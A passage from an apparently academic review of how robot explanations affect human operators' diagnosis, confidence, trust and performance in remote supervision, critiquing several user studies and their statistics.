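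Each participant saw only one style of explanation. The table gives an example of each style for a robot that stops because its battery is low, and compares the effects of the styles with those of the first, which only restated the robot's goal.

| What the robot tells the person | Correct diagnosis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal was to get from A to B | Little change | Little change |
| It could not follow its planned path | Slightly worse, not significant | Little change |
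| It set off, slowed down, stopped and could not go on | Slightly worse, not significant | Higher |
| It could not reach its destination because its power was low | Better | Higher |
| It set off, then slowed down and stopped because its power was low | Better | Higher |

The differences in understanding were large. Based on the reported statistics, explanation style accounted for about 30% of the variation in people's ranked correctness scores and about 32% in their ranked confidence scores.

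The third style is the worrying one because it made people more confident in their diagnosis without making them more accurate. It gave a history of the robot's movements without the circumstances that explained them, so it mostly repeated what people had just watched. An operator who feels sure of the cause has less reason to check the battery reading or ask another question. When the robot also gave the circumstances, both confidence and accuracy rose.

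Participants who read that the robot's power was low also had a much easier test, since the explanation more or less gave them the answer. The result shows that people can recognise a correct cause in a list after reading it, but not that they could predict the robot's next failure or use the explanation to fix this one. Robb and colleagues wrote all the explanations by hand to match the faults, so no participant read a fluent explanation that gave the wrong cause.

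*Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, the Heriot-Watt thesis, tested other differences in style. It evaluated users' preferences among causal, contrastive and counterfactual explanations (the last describe what the robot would have done in other circumstances). It reports that some styles improve situation awareness more than others. It also compares explanations from language models with those from templates. Preferences alone are weak evidence that a style helps, because people may not learn the most from the style they like best.

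### Trust measured by looking away

Many researchers expect people to trust a robot more once it has explained itself. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) tested this in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, using a questionnaire and a behavioural measure called neglect tolerance. Here, neglect tolerance means how willing people are to do their own work without watching the robot.

Sixty people played Snake, a video game they could not pause, while a small tracked robot called Cozmo drove across a large illustrated map beside them for about a minute. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Each person did three trials, each with a different map. The robot avoided those squares in one trial, entered one early in another, and entered one late in the other. Half the participants received a one-sentence explanation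 beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. The others heard only when to press the button.

People who trusted the robot should have watched it less and played the game better. Overall, the explanation had no significant effect on how participants played or how they rated their trust in the questionnaire. Participants with the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games on the first two maps, which suggests an early effect, but the groups were about equal by the third map. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation can help people get used to an unfamiliar robot.

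That conclusion is tentative because no comparison on an individual map was statistically significant. The researchers analysed about 20 measures from the game, the button and the questionnaire. Even if the explanation had no effect, its apparent effect would differ significantly between maps on about one measure by chance. It differed on three: key presses, lost games and whether people said they would trust robots less than before. Key presses and lost games come from the same game, so they are probably related. Everyone also used the maps in the same order, so the third trial may have differed because of its map.

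The experiment is useful for remote supervision mainly because the explanation was untrue. Cozmo was following a route the experimenters had chosen and could not sense where it was on the map. In two of the three trials, they sent it into a square it was supposedly programmed to avoid. If the early effect was real, people paid less attention because of an explanation that had nothing to do with the robot's movements.

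The consequences were mild. People in both groups reported the mistakes quickly and accurately, and their trust ratings fell after trials with a mistake. Those who had received the explanation were also more likely to say that the robot was malfunctioning when it entered a forbidden square, which makes sense because only they knew the square was forbidden. They had been given a false account of how the robot worked, but they could still judge its behavior because they knew what it was meant to do.

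All of this happened on a tabletop, where people could find the robot at a glance. An operator who looks away from a remote vehicle may have to read several displays to work out what has happened since.

### Repairing trust after something goes wrong

Explanations can also come after an event that damaged trust. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared two such explanations in a computer task that simulated a military mission. A partner, either a virtual human or a robot, led the way and warned of danger. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

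*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* repeatedly measured three parts of perceived trustworthiness: ability, benevolence (whether the partner means well by the person) and integrity (whether it acts on acceptable principles). It reports that explaining an error repaired all three, while explaining a choice repaired only perceived ability. Whether the partner was human or robotic made no difference.

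The part about choices fits how people judge one another. Someone who learns that a partner knowingly put them in danger has good reason to doubt that the partner will protect them next time. An operator may find it useful to know that a robot made such a choice, and a designer who played it down would be hiding the robot's actual priorities.

Restoring trust after an error is harder to justify. If a robot missed a threat because its detector failed, and nobody has fixed the detector, it will probably miss the next one. An honest explanation of the failure may be a reason to think better of the robot's integrity, but it doesn't make the robot any better at detecting threats. An operator who regained confidence in the detector after a well-worded explanation would be trusting it too much.

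In Webb, Huang and colleagues' *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a computer firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help immediately when asked. Such conflicts are likely when teammates work in different places, because the robot may know of something urgent that the person cannot see. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time among people who had received an explanation.

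This suggests that designers should not judge an explanation by the first reaction to it. But the similar initial drop doesn't prove that the explanation had no immediate effect. If the 38 people were split into two equal groups, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

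It also matters whether the robot was right to refuse. If it was dealing with a worse fire elsewhere, the operator should trust it again. But if it had misjudged the two fires, the same explanation would restore trust the robot had not earned. Webb and Hunt, in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose moving from trust repair to "trust satisficing", which means seeking good enough trust instead of maximum trust. This is a better aim for an operator, who needs to trust the robot enough to let it work while remaining doubtful enough to keep checking it.

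### The same failures, more trust

Robb and colleagues' study of the failing inspection robot also measured trust, using a questionnaire after the last video. Trust was highest among participants who had read the fullest explanations, which gave both history and circumstances, and lowest among those who had read only the robot's goal. The first group's trust was significantly higher than that of participants who had read only the goal or only that the robot could not follow its path. Explanation style accounted for about 7% of the variation in ranked trust scores, far less than it did for correctness or confidence.

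The robot completed both practice missions and failed the other five in every group, so people who trusted it more did so because of what they had read. Their trust may have been reasonable, since a robot that can identify its own flat battery is easier to manage than one that just stops, because the operator knows to recharge it. Or they may have judged a fluent robot to be more competent in general. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these reactions.

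Robb and colleagues also conclude that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error. They measured trust only once, at the end, so the study shows that people ended with different levels of trust, but not that trust fell and then recovered.

Among the vehicle specialists, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues found that average trust was highest, at 77%, with several detailed reasons, but self-rated understanding was highest with several brief ones. Trust was 72% with the brief style and 68% with a single detailed reason. None of these differences was significant, which is unsurprising with only seven people per group. The 95% interval for the gap between the highest and lowest trust scores runs from about −5 to 21 points. A company that chose a style by its trust score would have picked one that gave operators more to read and that they rated lower for understanding.

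### Performance

An experiment with a robot arm provides clearer evidence that showing people a robot's beliefs can change how well they work with it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software guesses which object the person wants and helps the arm reach it. The software blends the two sets of commands:

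$$u=(1-\alpha)\,u_h+\alpha\,u_r$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_r$ is the robot's and $u$ is the movement that results. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and rises as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. Suppose the person commands full speed left towards a bottle while the robot, with $\alpha$ at 0.7, commands full speed right towards a cup. The arm will move right at 40% of full speed. The person can feel that something is wrong, but can't tell whether the robot has guessed the wrong object or is taking an odd route to the right one.

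Twenty-five people from a university campus used a real robot arm in front of them to put groceries on shelves and sort rubbish for recycling. Each person tried six versions of the system, in random order within each task. One was plain remote control, and another helped without revealing its guess. The other four gave either the best guess alone or several possible objects with the robot's confidence in each, either on a screen or by voice.

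With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's goal for significantly more of the time than when the robot did not communicate its guess, and the guess changed significantly less often. After allowing for differences between people, the choice of interface accounted for about 25% of the variation in matching on the shelving task and 47% on the sorting task. The four kinds did not differ significantly, so people gained no measurable benefit from also seeing or hearing the robot's confidence in the alternatives.

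Belsare and colleagues describe changes in the robot's guess as corrections by the user. They argue that any difference must come from how people moved the joystick, since the software was the same throughout. This is reasonable, but a change of guess is an indirect measure. A person could correct the arm several times without changing the robot's guess, or change the guess by accident. The paper does not report whether people finished faster or made fewer mistakes with the objects.

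Trust improved much less consistently. On the sorting task, people rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 when the screen highlighted the best guess, compared with 4.6 when the robot helped silently. This was the only significant increase in either task. On the shelving task, the same display raised the average from 4.4 to 5.3, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All four interfaces improved coordination, so judging them by trust alone would have hidden the benefit of three of them.

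People's preferences, shown below, were different again.

| Version | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess on screen | 24% | 48% |
| All guesses on screen, with confidence | 52% | 16% |
| Best guess by voice | 12% | 16% |
| Likely guesses by voice, with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No help from the robot | 4% | 8% |

About half the participants liked seeing all the numbers when they had only bottles and condiments to shelve. Most of them no longer liked it when the table was cluttered, and one reported not even looking at the labels. Long spoken messages were the least popular kind of feedback. The robot's guess could change quickly, and each change triggered more speech while the person was trying to steer. One participant said the speech made it too hard to concentrate on the task.

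This feedback worked because the robot was inferring something the person already knew, namely which object they wanted. The person could see on the screen whether the robot was right and correct it with the joystick. The same feedback is harder to use with a vehicle on the seabed. When the vehicle reports a position error of 30 metres, its operator has no such knowledge to check the figure against. The nearest equivalent is the operator's own instruction. If the vehicle shows which area it is set to survey, the operator can verify at once that it matches what they asked for.

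### When an explanation gets in the way

Reading explanations takes time, and operators may have other displays to watch. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues asked the vehicle specialists whether the explanations would be worth reading. The brief style again scored highest, at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for several detailed reasons and 5.6 for a single detailed reason. The differences were not significant, and volunteers evaluating explanations may be more patient with them than an operator in the middle of a mission. The researchers left cognitive load, the mental effort needed to process the explanations, for later work.

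Messages can do harm if they lead people to accept the robot's mistakes. In the space-station simulation with an error-prone robot, some people who had to confirm its proposals knew less about the situation than those whose robot sent no messages. Those messages were questions, but an explanation that confidently states a wrong belief could have the same effect.

Timing matters for similar reasons. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of explainable vehicles, recommends that a vehicle explain its behavior when it does something its user doesn't expect. This includes behavior in unusual situations and behavior whose cause the user can't see, for example because the vehicle acted on information that did not come from its cameras. By this rule, an underwater vehicle would explain a climb in the middle of a survey line but not the turn at the end of it.

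The rule is sensible, but it depends on accurately judging what the operator expects. The review acknowledges that a vehicle may misjudge this and answer the wrong question. A routine climb may puzzle a novice but not an expert. Answering on request, as MIRIAM does, avoids the guesswork but helps only people who realise they should ask. The review also warns that users may come to depend on explanations and think less critically. If a vehicle explains only unusual actions, its operator may take silence to mean everything is normal, even when the software has failed to detect something unusual.

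### Why a higher trust score is not enough

Suppose, as before, that 90 of every 100 ascents by an underwater vehicle are routine and 10 follow a fault, and that an operator without explanations leaves the vehicle alone 70% of the time, whatever the cause. Suppose also that one company adds a reassuring message to every ascent, while another adds a message whose wording usually changes after a fault.

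| Message | Routine ascents left alone (of 90) | Faulty ascents left alone (of 10) | All ascents left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 7 | 70% |
| Always reassuring | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Different after most faults | 81 | 3 | 84% |

Judged by how often the operator relies on the vehicle, the reassuring message is the best of the three. It also leads the operator to miss three times as many faults as the informative one. The figure that separates them is the difference in reliance between cases where the robot is right and cases where it is wrong:

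$$D=P(\text{leave alone}\mid\text{routine})-P(\text{leave alone}\mid\text{fault})$$

$D$ is zero with no message or a reassuring one, and 60 percentage points with the informative message. A trust questionnaire at the end of a session gives something closer to the last column of the table, which is an average and can't be used to tell whether people trusted the robot at the right moments.

A general increase in trust can still do more good than harm, however. Compared with no message, the reassuring one prevents 18 needless interruptions and causes two more missed faults. It would therefore do less harm overall if a missed fault were less than nine times as bad as a needless interruption. Reassuring a nervous operator could be worthwhile when the vehicle is reliable and its missions are cheap. But the message helps only because most ascents are routine, and a sentence in the training manual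 would have the same effect.

To estimate $D$, an experiment needs a robot that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and participants who can act on their judgement of it. Rosenthal and Carter used such a robot. Their participants could report a mistake, but doing so did not stop the robot.

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) varied both how transparent a robot was and whether things turned out well. Its 82 participants gave a robot a goal in a virtual military mission, and the robot pursued it in an unexpected way. With this design, researchers can test whether transparency raises trust even when the outcome is bad. But each combination of transparency and outcome had only about 20 people. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in transparency's effect between good and bad outcomes, that difference would have to be about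 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large.

### Who took part, and what they could do

In 2019, Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed how researchers had evaluated explanations in 62 papers. About 59% included a user study, 9% used measures calculated by software, and 32% had no evaluation. Trust and transparency were among the most common reasons researchers gave for wanting explanations. The reviewers graded the results as good in 12 papers, arguable in 23 and poorly presented in 27, partly because so many had no evaluation to report. Researchers adapted explanations to the user in only about one paper in six, although a novice and an expert may need different ones.

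A newer review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), still criticises the lack of user studies testing whether explanations help the people they are meant for. It covers only autonomous driving, so the two reviews can't show whether the proportion has changed across robotics.

The experiments that do exist often differ from remote supervision in ways that matter.

| Study | Participants | Robot | What participants could do |
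|---|---|---|---|
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues | 21 underwater-vehicle specialists | Underwater vehicle in mission videos | Watch someone else ask questions |
| Robb and colleagues | 238 people recruited online | Simulated inspection robot on video | Say why it failed |
| Rosenthal and Carter | 60 people recruited through a university website | Small robot on the same table | Report its mistakes |
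| Belsare and colleagues | 25 people from a university campus | Robot arm in front of them | Steer it |

Only participants with the robot in front of them could change what it did. In the two studies about remote robots, people just watched and answered questions, so the results can't show whether an explanation would have led anyone to intervene sooner, or to leave a robot alone when it was working properly.

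Results from the general public may not apply to professionals either. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt studied how apologies and statements of uncertainty affect trust in an artificial teammate. Their findings differed between military and civilian participants, and they advise designers to consider the culture of the organisation that will use the system. Robb and colleagues caution that their fullest explanations might be too wordy for expert operators, which would fit the specialists' preference for brief ones.

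Each of these studies was also short. Cozmo's three journeys took about a minute each, and the sessions with the robot arm lasted about 75 minutes. An operator may work with the same vehicle for years. The early benefit in the Cozmo experiment had disappeared by the third journey, while the specialists who received a single reason seemed to be catching up by their third video. Explanations might therefore help most in an operator's first week, or they might take months to start helping, and a single session can't show which.

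Some researchers now measure several outcomes in the same experiment. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) compares how types of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a spaceflight simulator. Measuring these together can reveal that people like and trust an explanation that makes them slower or less aware of the situation. With only a trust questionnaire, the same explanation would appear successful.
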